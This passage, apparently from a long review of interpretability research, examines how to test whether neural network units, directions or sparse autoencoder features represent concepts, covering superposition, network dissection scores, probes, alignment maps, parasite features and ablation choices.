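The researcher must also say which part of the model to test. The simplest choice is a unit, but Räz describes a unit that responds to both cats and cars. One explanation is the superposition hypothesis, according to which a layer has fewer units than there are concepts worth representing, so the model learns to represent several concepts with the same units.

Three concepts can share two units if the activations can be negative. Suppose the network adds (1, 0) to the activations for a cat, (−0.5, 0.87) for a car and (−0.5, −0.87) for a cloud, and each concept's own numbers serve as the weights for reading it off. A photograph of a cat then gives 1 for "cat" and −0.5 for the other two, and if later units set negative values to zero, only the cat remains. A photograph of a cat and a car gives a weaker but still readable 0.5 for each. With all three present,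 the activations cancel to zero and no concept is readable. Superposition therefore works best if few concepts occur at once.

In this example the first unit reacts to all three concepts. Removing it would erase the cat concept and weaken the other two, and a researcher who had chosen this unit as the model part could not say which concept it represents. The three directions are the better choice. Under the linear representation hypothesis, networks encode information in linear subspaces, which are single directions or the planes and larger spaces that several directions span, so a unit is just one direction among many. According to a competing view, the privileged bases hypothesis, units do have a special status.

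In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) tested whether individual units are easier to interpret than random combinations of units. An earlier study had found that the two were equally easy to interpret. They took a layer of 256 units from AlexNet, an image network they had trained to recognise places, and applied a random rotation to it. The rotation replaces the 256 activations with 256 weighted sums of them and leaves all distances and angles unchanged.

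A rotation loses no information. If the rest of the network first undoes it, the predictions stay exactly the same. But Bau and colleagues found that the number of distinct concepts matched by at least one unit fell by 80% after the rotation. They judged matches by how much a unit's most active regions overlapped with labelled regions of the images. The number fell gradually as they increased the rotation.

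Single units are therefore not arbitrary directions, at least in this network. But the experiment compares them only with random directions, and a direction chosen to fit a concept might match it better than any unit does. Freiesleben accepts that the matches between units and concepts are not random but thinks most are weak.

Other experiments support using chosen directions. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that had learned the task with two pairs of objects. Researchers tested whether it first works out if the objects within each pair are the same and then compares the two answers. They could not find sets of units that corresponded to these intermediate answers until they applied a rotation trained for the purpose. The rotation that hid concepts in AlexNet was random rather than trained. In the study of colour and shape, a single colour vector could change the perceived colour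 of objects of many shapes.

Researchers can also find directions without choosing a concept first. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few components from a long list. Each component, or feature, has a direction and is inactive for most inputs. A researcher looks at the inputs that activate a feature and gives it a name, such as "plural nouns". The researcher must still choose instances, because testing whether the name is right requires examples and contrasting cases, just as it does for a unit.

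Sparse autoencoders have become popular partly because many researchers assume that the units of language models are uninterpretable. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, dispute this. They looked for the smallest set of neurons or features that controls how Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, chooses between verb forms such as "is" and "are". They used sentences like "The secretaries near the cars", paired with the same sentence with a singular subject, and searched on 300 pairs for each of four sentence types. On 40 new pairs of each type, they then checked two things:

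- **Faithfulness.** If everything outside the set is fixed at its average activation, does the model still prefer the right verb?
- **Completeness.** If the set itself is fixed at its average, does the preference disappear?

About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both. With the best method for ranking the candidates, neurons did as well as the features of sparse autoencoders trained on the same kind of layer. Neurons also avoid some drawbacks of features. An autoencoder reproduces the activations only approximately, which leaves part of them unexplained, and it may split one concept across several features.

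The result depends on where in the model one looks for neurons. Each layer of a language model contains a block that computes many activations, puts each through a nonlinear function, and then mixes them into a shorter output. Arora and colleagues used the activations before the mixing. Earlier comparisons used the numbers after it, which required sets about 100 times larger. Arora and colleagues suspect the difference arises because the nonlinear function acts on each activation separately, which favors aligning concepts with single neurons during training. Nothing favors this alignment after the mixing.

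These results support treating neurons as building blocks, but not the claim that each one represents a concept. The set of 200 neurons covers everything the model needs to get from the subject to the verb, and "plural subject" is only part of this. To claim that some of these neurons represent "plural", a researcher would still have to say which ones and test them as a group.

### When any combination counts as a part

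Directions and groups of neurons count as model parts only because Freiesleben allows combinations. Without a limit on how complicated a combination can be, his tests become very easy to pass.

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved this for a common way of comparing networks with algorithms. The researcher writes down an algorithm with an intermediate variable, such as whether the first two objects are the same. A reversible function called an alignment map converts a layer's activations into an equally long list of numbers, some of which are supposed to hold the variable. The researcher replaces those numbers with the ones from another input, converts the list back into activations, and runs the rest of the network. If the output always changes as the algorithm predicts, the network counts as implementing the algorithm.

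Their theorem says that if the map can be any reversible function, such a match exists between any network and any algorithm that meet five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- Every layer has activations that lead to each possible output.
- The network is large enough, and suitably ordered, for the algorithm's steps to fit into it.
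- The network solves the task.

The problem comes from the second and third conditions. If every input produces different activations, the activations identify the input, like a serial number. A sufficiently complicated map can then compute from the activations whether the first two objects are the same and put the answer in the new list. When someone changes that answer, the map can convert the list back into activations that make the network produce the required output, so the researcher credits the network with computation that the map did.

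Sutter and colleagues also found such maps in practice. One task was to complete sentences in which two people, say Juana and Kristi, find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the right continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has a variable for the order in which the names appear. With a small neural network as the map, they matched this algorithm perfectly to language models with random weights. They also matched it to two small trained models that could not do the task. A larger model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complicated map matched the algorithm to it almost perfectly at every stage of training.

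Linear maps gave more sensible results. They came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their success roughly followed the model's progress on the task. Sutter and colleagues admit that they cannot formally justify allowing only linear maps, although these results make that restriction appealing. There is also evidence that networks sometimes encode information nonlinearly. Geiger and colleagues mention small networks, trained to repeat sequences, in which the direction of the activations encodes a symbol's identity and their size encodes its position. As of August 2025, they knew of no such case for a causal variable in a large pretrained language model.

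### Replies and restrictions

Geiger and colleagues recognise an old argument in this theorem. The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that, on a naive account of what it means to carry out a computation, almost any physical object carries out almost any computation. The usual reply was to require that the object's parts also have the right causal relations. The theorem shows that this requirement is not enough if the object may be divided into parts in any way.

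Geiger and colleagues see the result as partly positive. A researcher can use the map to change the network so that it behaves as if "same" had become "different", and this kind of control is much of what people want from a causal explanation. If the only aim is to explain one precisely limited behaviour, they see little reason to ask for more.

But researchers usually want to predict what a network will do with new inputs, and a contrived map is likely to fail at this. Sutter and colleagues found that their map no longer worked well when the test sentences contained names that had not occurred in training. Geiger and colleagues prefer linear maps for this reason. A part that is close to how the network itself works is more likely to take the right value for a new input. They cite a study in which parts found with linear maps helped predict how well a model would do on variants of a task,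 such as comparing prices in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

Sutter and colleagues advise deciding case by case. If there is reason to think the network encodes the concept linearly, the researcher can restrict the map to linear functions. Otherwise, the researcher has to weigh the map's success against its complexity, as when training probes. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, hold more generally that matching an algorithm is necessary but not sufficient for a model to implement it. They also point to a proof that one algorithm can fit several sets of components and one set can fit several algorithms.

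*Parasite Features* uses a thought experiment to show that even linear maps can go wrong. A normal English language model is given an extra neuron whose value is −1 if the subject of a sentence is masculine and 1 if it is feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it cannot influence anything. Another direction in the same layer controls whether the next verb is singular or plural, with a value of −0.5 for "is" and 0.5 for "are". "The man" then has the values (−1, −0.5) and "the woman" has (1, −0.5).

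A researcher could also choose the diagonal between the two as the part, whose value is the sum of the two numbers. This sum is −1.5 for the man and 0.5 for the woman, so it distinguishes them perfectly. Replacing the man's value on the diagonal with the woman's raises the sum by 2, adding 1 to each number. The result is (0, 0.5), and the model continues "the man" with "are". The experiment falsely suggests that the model uses gender to choose between singular and plural.

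Sutter and colleagues call such a part a parasite feature. It joins a direction that distinguishes the inputs to an unrelated direction that changes the output. They found one for gender and verb number in the language model Pythia-1b, using a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. They found another for the carry in Llama 3.1 8B, which is more worrying because a researcher would expect to find a carry there. When they removed the two dimensions they had found with the map, the model's accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. They acknowledge that other components may have compensated for the loss, so the small drop is strong evidence but not proof that the model does not use this part.

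For comparison, they applied the same kind of map to something the model really does, matching the verb to a singular or plural subject. There, the direction that distinguished the inputs could be aligned with the one that changed the output, whereas in the two parasitic cases the directions were at right angles. The stated role of the concept provides another check. With the same kind of map, Sutter and colleagues could also use the carry to shift the model's answers by amounts other than 10, which no account of a carry would predict. A researcher who found a part by searching for a desired effect can therefore repeat the search with an effect the concept should not have. If that search succeeds just as easily, the original success is little evidence that the part represents the concept.

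## Testing coactivation

Once the concept, its instances and the model part are settled, a researcher can test coactivation by showing the model inputs with and without the concept, recording the part's activation for each, and measuring how well the activation matches the concept's presence. The choice of measure matters because a part can do well on one and badly on another. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) lists about a dozen measures from published studies.

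### Network dissection

Bau and colleagues introduced network dissection in 2017. It checks whether a unit is active at the places in a picture where people see the concept. The steps are:

1. Collect images with labels for what is visible where. Bau and colleagues merged several existing collections, most of them labelled pixel by pixel, which gave them over a thousand concepts, including objects, parts, materials, textures and colours.
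2. Run every image through the network and record the unit's activation at each position.
3. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the data set.
4. Enlarge the unit's map of activations to the size of the image, and mark the region above the threshold.
5. Compare this region, M, with the region L that carries the concept's label. The score is the intersection over union (IoU), summed over the images: IoU = Σ|M ∩ L| / Σ|M ∪ L|.
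6. Give the unit the label of its best-scoring concept, and count it as a detector if the score is above 4%.

In their 2020 study of the scene network, Bau and colleagues raised the share of positions in step 3 to 1% and used another network to label the images.

Suppose the images have 10,000 positions in total. Airplanes cover 300 of them, and the unit is active at 100:

| | Airplane | No airplane |
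|---|---|---|
| Unit active | 60 | 40 |
| Unit inactive | 240 | 9,660 |

The two regions share 60 positions and together cover 340, so the IoU is 60/340, or about 18%. Precision, the share of the unit's active positions that show an airplane, is 60/100, or 60%. Recall, the share of airplane positions at which the unit is active, is 60/300, or 20%. Accuracy would be useless here because this unit's accuracy is 97.2%, while a unit that was never active would reach 97%.

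Precision and recall together can also help show what is wrong with a label. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) explains that low precision with high recall suggests that a neuron responds to several unrelated things or to something more general than the proposed concept. High precision with low recall suggests that the neuron responds to something more specific, such as French nouns rather than French text in general.

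### How low is a low score?

Freiesleben considers most matches between units and concepts weak because of these scores. He points out that even the best examples from 2017 reach only about 30%, and that the 4% cut-off is surprisingly low and given without justification. In the network with the most matches, a ResNet, only a small fraction of the units pass this cut-off for any concept, yet up to 37 units match "airplane".

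The percentages are hard to judge because the threshold limits how high they can be. For example, if the threshold lets a unit be active at only 0.5% of positions and the concept covers 5% of them, the unit's IoU can be at most 0.5/5, or 10%, even if the unit is active only on the concept. In general, the highest possible IoU is the smaller of the two shares divided by the larger, so it can reach 100% only when the shares are equal.

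The limit on the 2017 scores also depends on which images are counted. Bau and colleagues set the threshold on the whole data set but computed each score only on images with at least one label of the same category, such as objects or textures. Suppose those images made up half of the data and contained all of the unit's active positions. The unit would then be active on 1% of them, compared with 0.5% of the whole data set, and the limit would be 20% for a concept that covers 5% of them. A score of 30% may therefore be close to the best possible for a large object but mediocre for a small one.

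The same arithmetic supports Freiesleben's objection to the cut-off. If a concept covers 0.5% of the positions, a perfect match is possible, but a unit can pass with a precision of only 7.7%, so over 92% of its active positions lie outside the concept. Bau and colleagues used the cut-off mainly to compare networks, and report that the networks' ranking stays the same under other cut-offs. That is a good reason to use it for rankings, but it doesn't justify saying that a unit just above 4% represents anything.

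Bau and colleagues also asked people whether the labels fit. Raters saw the 15 image patches that activated a unit most and judged whether a phrase described most of them. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of human-written labels. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the automatic labels. Because the raters saw only patches with high activations, this test could not measure how often a unit fails to activate when its concept is present.

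How well a unit seems to match a concept can depend heavily on the measure. For unit 150 of the scene network, Bau and colleagues report an IoU of only 9.0% for airplanes. They then tested the unit on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, two of which are airliners and warplanes. They counted a photograph as an airplane if the unit's activation exceeded 23.4 anywhere in it. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of airplanes recognised and the share of other photographs rejected, was 85.6%, compared with 50% for guessing.

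The second task is easier because the unit only has to indicate that an airplane is present, not trace its outline. The unit's map has 14 × 14 positions for an image of 224 × 224 pixels, which is too coarse to outline a wing. The reference labels were also imperfect, since the network that supplied them had a mean IoU of only 23.4% on objects.

However, 85.6% accuracy still allows many false positives when a concept is rare. If the unit makes errors equally often on photographs with and without airplanes, then given one photograph from each of the 1,000 classes, it would respond to one or both of the two airplanes and to about 144 of the other 998 photographs. Unit 150 is clearly related to airplanes, but most of the ImageNet photographs that activate it this strongly would show something else.

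The 37 airplane units are evidence against the idea that a network keeps each concept in one place, but not against coactivation for any individual unit or for the group. Some units might respond to airplanes seen from below and others to tails or engines. A researcher could test the group by checking whether at least one unit, or a weighted sum of the units, is active whenever there is an airplane.

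### Average activations and favourite images

Researchers who have labels for whole images, but not for regions, often use the class selectivity index. It compares a unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, μ₁, with its average for all other classes, μ₂:

(μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂)

For activations that are never negative, the index runs from 0, when the averages are equal, to 1, when only one class activates the unit. The index can be high even for a unit that detects its class poorly. For example, a unit might be tested on 100 photographs of airplanes and 10,000 others, and have an activation of 10 for ten of the airplanes and 50 of the other photographs, and zero for the rest. The averages are then 1 and 0.05, and the index is 0.90. But the unit misses 90% of the airplanes, and 50 of the 60 photographs that activate it show no airplane.

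*Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) found this pattern in real networks. It compared several measures on many units in AlexNet and concluded that precision and the selectivity index were misleadingly high. The most selective units recognised few members of their class, or responded to many images outside it, or both. The article recommends reporting hits and false alarms, and argues that such networks do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers.

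A network can also predict well without selective units. Freiesleben cites experiments by Leavitt and Morcos, who added a term controlling selectivity to the training objective. Discouraging selectivity sometimes improved the predictions, and encouraging it made them worse. Bau and colleagues found something similar with batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales activations during training. Considerably fewer concepts matched a unit when they used it, but the network's accuracy was slightly higher (50.5%, compared with 50.0% without it). If no single unit passes the test, the concept may still coactivate with a direction.

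Activation maximisation needs no labels. A computer starts with an arbitrary image and repeatedly changes its pixels to raise the unit's activation, and a person then interprets the result. Freiesleben objects that the resulting image depends heavily on the starting point, the exact objective and chance. For one unit, three slightly different runs produced images in which people see cat heads, car fronts and the bodies of bees.

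Collecting the real photographs that activate the unit most strongly avoids the strange look of these images, but both methods sample only the extreme top of the unit's range. A unit whose 15 highest-activating photographs all show airplanes may respond almost as strongly to gulls, and it may barely respond to most airplanes.

### Probes and information

If the model part is a direction or a whole layer, the usual instrument is a probe. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, uses probes to make the information requirement precise. The activations must bear information about the property. The natural measure of this is mutual information:

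I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

Here Z is the property and h is the set of activations. H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property before one knows the activations, and H(Z | h) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. If half the photographs show an airplane, H(Z) is 1 bit.

Nobody can calculate H(Z | h) directly for a large network, but a probe gives an upper limit. A probe assigns a probability to each possible answer, and its cross-entropy loss is the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability it gave to the right answer. On average, this loss cannot be lower than H(Z | h). If a probe always gives the right answer a probability of 0.8, its loss is 0.32 bits, so the activations carry at least 0.68 bits about airplanes. Harding therefore proposes that activations bear information about a property if one can find a probe with a sufficiently low loss on new inputs.

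An unsuccessful probe proves much less than a successful one, since a better probe might succeed. The information is in the pattern of activations across inputs, so an activation of 25 carries no information about airplanes unless we know how the activations differ between photographs with and without airplanes.

The pixels of a photograph already contain all the information that a later layer could reveal about airplanes. Researchers therefore usually restrict probes to linear functions, as they do with alignment maps, so that a probe succeeds only if the information is easy to read. Gurnee and colleagues also limited how many neurons a probe could use. They searched seven language models for over 100 properties. In the middle layers, they found single neurons that seemed dedicated to a particular kind of context, such as Python code, while in the early layers many properties were spread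 over several neurons. They warn that nobody can yet show conclusively that a neuron responds to only one thing.

### Active only when, or active whenever

A part of the model has high precision if it is active only when the concept is present, and high recall if it is active whenever the concept is present. Freiesleben writes that the part should coactivate when the model is shown instances of the concept, which mainly requires high recall. Lists of the images that activate a part most strongly are evidence of precision at best.

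In a network that generates pictures of kitchens, Bau and colleagues could use unit 314 to predict with 78.2% accuracy whether a picture would contain a large window. But the network often generated large windows while the unit was inactive, presumably because other units can also produce them.

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) estimated something close to recall for sparse autoencoder features without naming the concept. They collected 15 passages that activate a feature and had a language model write ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it.

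They applied this to an autoencoder with about a million features, trained on Google's language model Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on a standard test of interpretability, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 with 0.2 or less. In a blind comparison, people found 79% of the new passages that failed to activate a feature indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of those that did activate it. The low sensitivity was therefore not due to poor passages.

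Only 6% of the interpretable features had such low sensitivity. But Tian and colleagues had to leave out rare features and those that stopped responding on shortened passages, which excluded 79% of the features in the largest autoencoders. The remaining features are probably simpler than average. Average sensitivity fell as autoencoders grew, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million.

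In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) discovered one reason a feature can miss clear instances. They studied whether features represent a word's first letter, which is convenient because the right answer is never in doubt. One feature in Gemma 2 2B seemed to represent "starts with S". Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), was 0.81. But the feature was inactive for the word "short".

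This happens because training rewards an autoencoder for using few features at once. When the word "short" occurs, the autoencoder has to reproduce the sum of two directions, one for "starts with S" and one for the word itself. It can do this with two active features, one for each direction, or with a single feature whose direction is already the sum. The single feature is equally accurate, so training favors it. The "short" feature then includes the "starts with S" direction, and the separate "starts with S" feature stays inactive on that word.

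Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every one of the several hundred autoencoders they tested. Changing how many features are active at once didn't solve the problem. Autoencoders with few active features tended to have high precision and low recall, and those with many tended to have the reverse.

A linear probe, however, correctly classified "short" as a word that starts with S. The model had the information in a consistent direction, but the autoencoder's description of it was incomplete. If a feature has low recall, a researcher should therefore try a probe before concluding that the model itself treats some instances differently.

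Which of the two claims matters more depends on how someone wants to use the part. Tian and colleagues give the example of a feature for harmful requests. If it responds only to harmful requests but misses many of them, studying it teaches us how the model handles the requests it detects, but little about how the model handles harmful requests in general.

### Random labels and untrained networks

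A probe can score well because it has learned the task itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes detecting this by training a probe on a second task with random labels. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains the procedure for parts of speech. The researcher gives each word in the vocabulary a random label, so "walk" might be labeled an adjective. The researcher then relabels all the texts to match, trains the same kind of probe on them, and subtracts its accuracy from the accuracy on the real task.

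The difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on the random one is called selectivity, which is unrelated to the class selectivity index. Suppose a large probe reaches 97% on the real task and 92% on the random one, while a small probe reaches 96% and 70%. The small probe's result is much better evidence about the activations, because that probe could not just memorise which word has which label. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than multilayer ones with similar accuracy.

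Critics have questioned whether random labels are a fair comparison. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real texts but has only one label in the control task. The best solution to such a task is pure memorisation, so the task is not much like a linguistic one. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case where the control was misleading. A new kind of probe reached 74.48% on random labels, only 19.80 points less than on the real ones. This would have made it the least selective probe in the study, although a comparison with other evidence had suggested the opposite. Activations usually reveal which word the model is reading, and in this task the word determines the label, which undermines the control's assumption that activations cannot contain the random labels.

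A control is more useful if it keeps a specific rival explanation intact. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would help the model when transplanted into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning helped more often, so a probe could have done well using position alone. The control therefore shuffled the labels only among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat it. For unit 150, one could shuffle the labels "airplane" and "no airplane" among photographs of airfields. If the unit responded only to runways, it would match the real labels no better than the shuffled ones.

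The second control is to repeat the whole test on a network with random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this for sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model then described each feature from examples and tried to judge from the description which words activate the feature.

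In the larger models, the features of random networks scored about the same as those of trained networks, but the gap was wider in small models. The scores fell almost to chance only when Heap and colleagues replaced each word's input with fresh noise every time the word occurred.

This is probably because random weights preserve much of the structure of the input. A random network still produces different activations for different words, so an autoencoder can find a feature for the word "short", and that feature is easy to describe. On average, though, features of the random networks responded to fewer different words than those of the trained networks. Features also became less tied to single words in later layers of the trained networks, but not in the random ones.

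Heap and colleagues found that the scores don't show that a feature is learned, though they don't deny that autoencoders find learned features in trained models. This matters because Freiesleben's definition is about learned concepts. If a part coactivates with "short" as well before training as after, the coactivation is real, but the network did not have to learn anything for it.

### Units that respond to an absence

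All the measures so far, except information, test whether a part is more active when the concept is present. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) show in *What is Missing?* that this overlooks a common kind of neuron, one that encodes the absence of a concept. They say a neuron does this if adding the concept to an input lowers the neuron's activation.

Such a neuron needs a negative weight from something that detects the concept, and another input that activates the neuron. For example, a neuron that helps to recognise Irish setters might have a weight of 1 for a reddish coat and −1.5 for a spaniel's snout. A setter with a coat activation of 2 gives the neuron an activation of 2. A spaniel with the same coat activation and a snout activation of 1 gives 0.5. A photograph of a car has no spaniel's snout either, but it gives 0 because there is no coat to activate the neuron.

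Hesse and colleagues looked for this in three image classifiers. For each channel or neuron in the last layer before the classification, they took the 100 images with the highest activations, inserted a small patch from another image into a corner, and measured the activation again. The averages were:

| Network | No patch | Random patch | Patch that activates the unit least | Patch that activates the unit most |
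|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 | 3.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 | −0.17 |

Random patches made little difference. A unit's least-activating patches suppressed it strongly in the first two networks and more weakly in the third. Those patches often showed a similar class, such as another breed of dog. The experiment shows that something in the patches suppresses the units, but not which concept it is.

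Activation maximisation cannot show that a unit encodes the absence of a concept, because the image that activates the unit most will leave the concept out. Hesse and colleagues recommend also searching for the images that activate it least. Freiesleben noted that minimising a unit's activation suggests different concepts from maximising it, and took this as a reason to distrust the images. If Hesse and colleagues are right, both results can be correct. The search for the least activating images has to use the unit's summed input before the nonlinear function is applied, because a function that turns negative sums into zero gives a suppressed unit the same output as an inactive one.

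Overlooking absences can have practical consequences. Hesse and colleagues trained a network on photographs of skin lesions in which every benign lesion, and no malignant one, had a coloured patch beside it. They then used a standard method to stop the network from treating the patch as a sign of a benign lesion. The network still recognised only 17% of malignant lesions with a patch, because it had also learned to treat the absence of a patch as a sign of malignancy. When they discouraged this as well, it recognised 43%.

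Freiesleben's coactivation condition, taken literally, excludes units of this kind. It could be reworded to require that adding the concept to an otherwise unchanged input reliably changes the part's activation in a direction the researcher has stated in advance. The direction would be up for unit 150 and down for the setter neuron and the spaniel's snout.

The words "otherwise unchanged" are necessary because, without them, a unit that responds to cats would count as encoding the absence of airplanes. Few photographs of airplanes contain cats, so the unit is less active on them than on the average photograph. To rule out this explanation for the lower activation, researchers can add an airplane to photographs of cats and check whether the activation falls further than when they add a random patch of the same size.

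## Testing functional role by removing a part

A unit may be active whenever a photograph shows an airplane and still contribute nothing to the network's prediction. To find out what it contributes, researchers remove it from the network (an ablation) and check which predictions get worse.

### What to put in place of an activation

Nobody can simply delete an activation, because the next layer needs some number to multiply by its weights. An ablation replaces the activation with another value, and the result depends on which one. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compare the usual choices:

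| Method | Replacement | Assumption or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Assumes that zero is a neutral value |
| Mean | The part's average activation | Assumes that the average is neutral, though the part may never take this value |
| Resample | The activation on another, randomly chosen input | The value is realistic but may conflict with the rest of the network |
| Counterfactual | The activation on a version of the input without the relevant property | Someone has to construct this version, and it may still give away useful information |
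| Optimal | The constant that does the least damage | Someone has to search for this constant separately for each task |

Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can do damage: deletion, the loss of information that the part carried about the input, and spoofing, the insertion of false information. Suppose a unit's activation is 10 for photographs with an airplane and 0 for all others. Setting it to zero on a photograph of an airfield signals to the rest of the network that there is no airplane, instead of only removing the information about whether there is one. Only deletion shows what the part contributes, so a good ablation minimizes spoofing.

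Optimal ablation does this by replacing the activation with the constant

a* = argminₐ E[L(M(X, a), M(X))]

Here M(X) is the network's normal output for the input X, M(X, a) is its output with the part fixed at a, and L measures how far apart the two outputs are. No replacement that is independent of the input can do less damage on average than the best constant. The average damage from a random replacement is an average of the damage from different constants, so it can't be lower than the damage from the best one. Any damage beyond that must therefore come from spoofing.

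For example, suppose that one photograph in ten shows an airplane, the network's output is the unit's activation, and L is the squared difference. The average L is then 10 if we replace the activation with 0, 9 if we replace it with the mean of 1, and 18 if we replace it with the activation for a random photograph. No constant gives a smaller average L than the mean. Resampling doubles the average L compared with using the mean, because the replacement varies too.

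The differences are just as large in real networks. Li and Janson removed components of GPT-2 small, an early language model, while it completed sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. For the median component, replacing the output with the best constant did 33% as much damage as replacing it with the mean, 18% as much as resampling it and 11% as much as setting it to zero. Most of the damage from zero ablation on this task was therefore spoofing.

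Setting a part's output to zero can do more or less damage than setting it to its mean, depending on the network. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains that zero tends to be harsh in transformers because every component adds its output to a running total that later components read, and a zero can push this total outside its usual range. But Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found that fixing units of an image network at their mean did more damage than fixing them at zero. This is probably because many units in such networks are inactive for most inputs, which makes zero a more usual value for them than the mean. A result is more convincing if it holds for both replacements.

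Researchers normally leave the rest of the network as it is. If they retrained it after the ablation, it could learn to do without the part, and the experiment would no longer show what the original network relied on.

### The dispute over selective units

Morcos and colleagues used ablation to test whether units that respond mainly to one class are especially important. One of their networks classified handwritten digits, another classified small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10), and a third classified ImageNet photographs. They set one unit at a time to zero, measured how much the network's error on test images increased, and compared the increase with the unit's class selectivity index.

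The correlation between a unit's selectivity and its importance was 0.095 for the digits and −0.428 for CIFAR-10. It should have been clearly positive if selective units were the most important. The negative correlation for CIFAR-10 came mostly from the early layers. On ImageNet, removing selective units did no more damage than removing others. Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective units may even harm a network, and that methods based on studying them may be misleading. They measured selectivity for whole classes, however, and noted that their results might not apply to units selective for features.

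Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy was the wrong thing to measure. They removed a unit that responded to beds from a version of AlexNet trained on the 365 scene types. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms.

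The two findings are compatible because each class makes up only 1/365 of the test, so a loss of 23 points in one class lowers overall accuracy by 0.06 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. The largest loss was 50 points, for waterfalls, after a unit that responded to waterfalls was removed.

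With 365 classes, removing a unit will hurt some by chance. As a control, Zhou and colleagues repeated the experiment, removing random directions instead of units. They rotated the layer's activations, set one rotated coordinate to zero, and reversed the rotation. Removing a unit usually hurt the worst-affected class more than removing a random direction did, so chance alone does not explain the losses.

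They also tested whether a unit's coactivation with concepts predicts its role. Using data from three networks, they trained a simple classifier to predict which scene type removing a unit would harm most, given only how well the unit's activations overlapped with each labelled concept. On two other networks, the classifier was right for 38.7% of the units. Guessing at random among the 365 scene types would be right 0.3% of the time, though always naming the most frequently affected type would do better. Coactivation therefore helps predict functional role, but for most units it did not identify the scene type that removal harmed most.

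Bau and colleagues extended this to groups of units in 2020. They took the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of their scene network and ranked them by how much the removal of each one hurt the recognition of ski resorts. The four most important units responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. They then removed whole groups:

| Units removed | Accuracy for ski resorts (chance: 50%) | Accuracy for all classes (chance: 0.27%) |
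|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The ski resort figures come from a two-way choice between ski resorts and all other scenes, with both sides weighted equally. If the network hardly ever mistook another scene for a ski resort, the figures imply that it recognised about 63% of ski resorts before any units were removed, 28% without the four units and 7% without the twenty.

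Bau and colleagues repeated this for all 365 scene types. Removing the 20 units most important to a class lowered accuracy for that class to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points. They ranked the units on training images and measured accuracy on different ones, so these results do not come from selecting units that happened to matter for the test images.

This is good evidence that a few units have a specific role in recognising ski resorts. It is weaker evidence that one of them represents snow, because the researchers chose the units for their effect on ski resorts. A unit that represents snow should also matter for recognising other snowy scenes, and not for recognising beaches. The researchers found some evidence of this broader role, since the units that best matched a concept tended to be among the four most important for many scene types, as one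 would expect if they represent objects that occur in many scenes.

### Networks trained to be more or less selective

Ablation shows what a trained network relies on, but not whether it had to learn to rely on it. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, studied this by changing the training. Their networks minimised

loss = classification error − α × average class selectivity

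A negative α discourages selective units and a positive α encourages them. In a network trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, discouraging selectivity lowered the average selectivity index from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. In a CIFAR-10 network, reducing selectivity by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by only about 2 percentage points. Encouraging selectivity lowered the Tiny ImageNet network's accuracy at every strength tested, to about 25% in the extreme case.

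Selectivity might have moved from single units to directions. To check this, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the weighted sum of activations with the highest selectivity. That highest selectivity fell too, but it hardly changed in the last two convolutional layers, so directions near the output could remain selective even if units did not.

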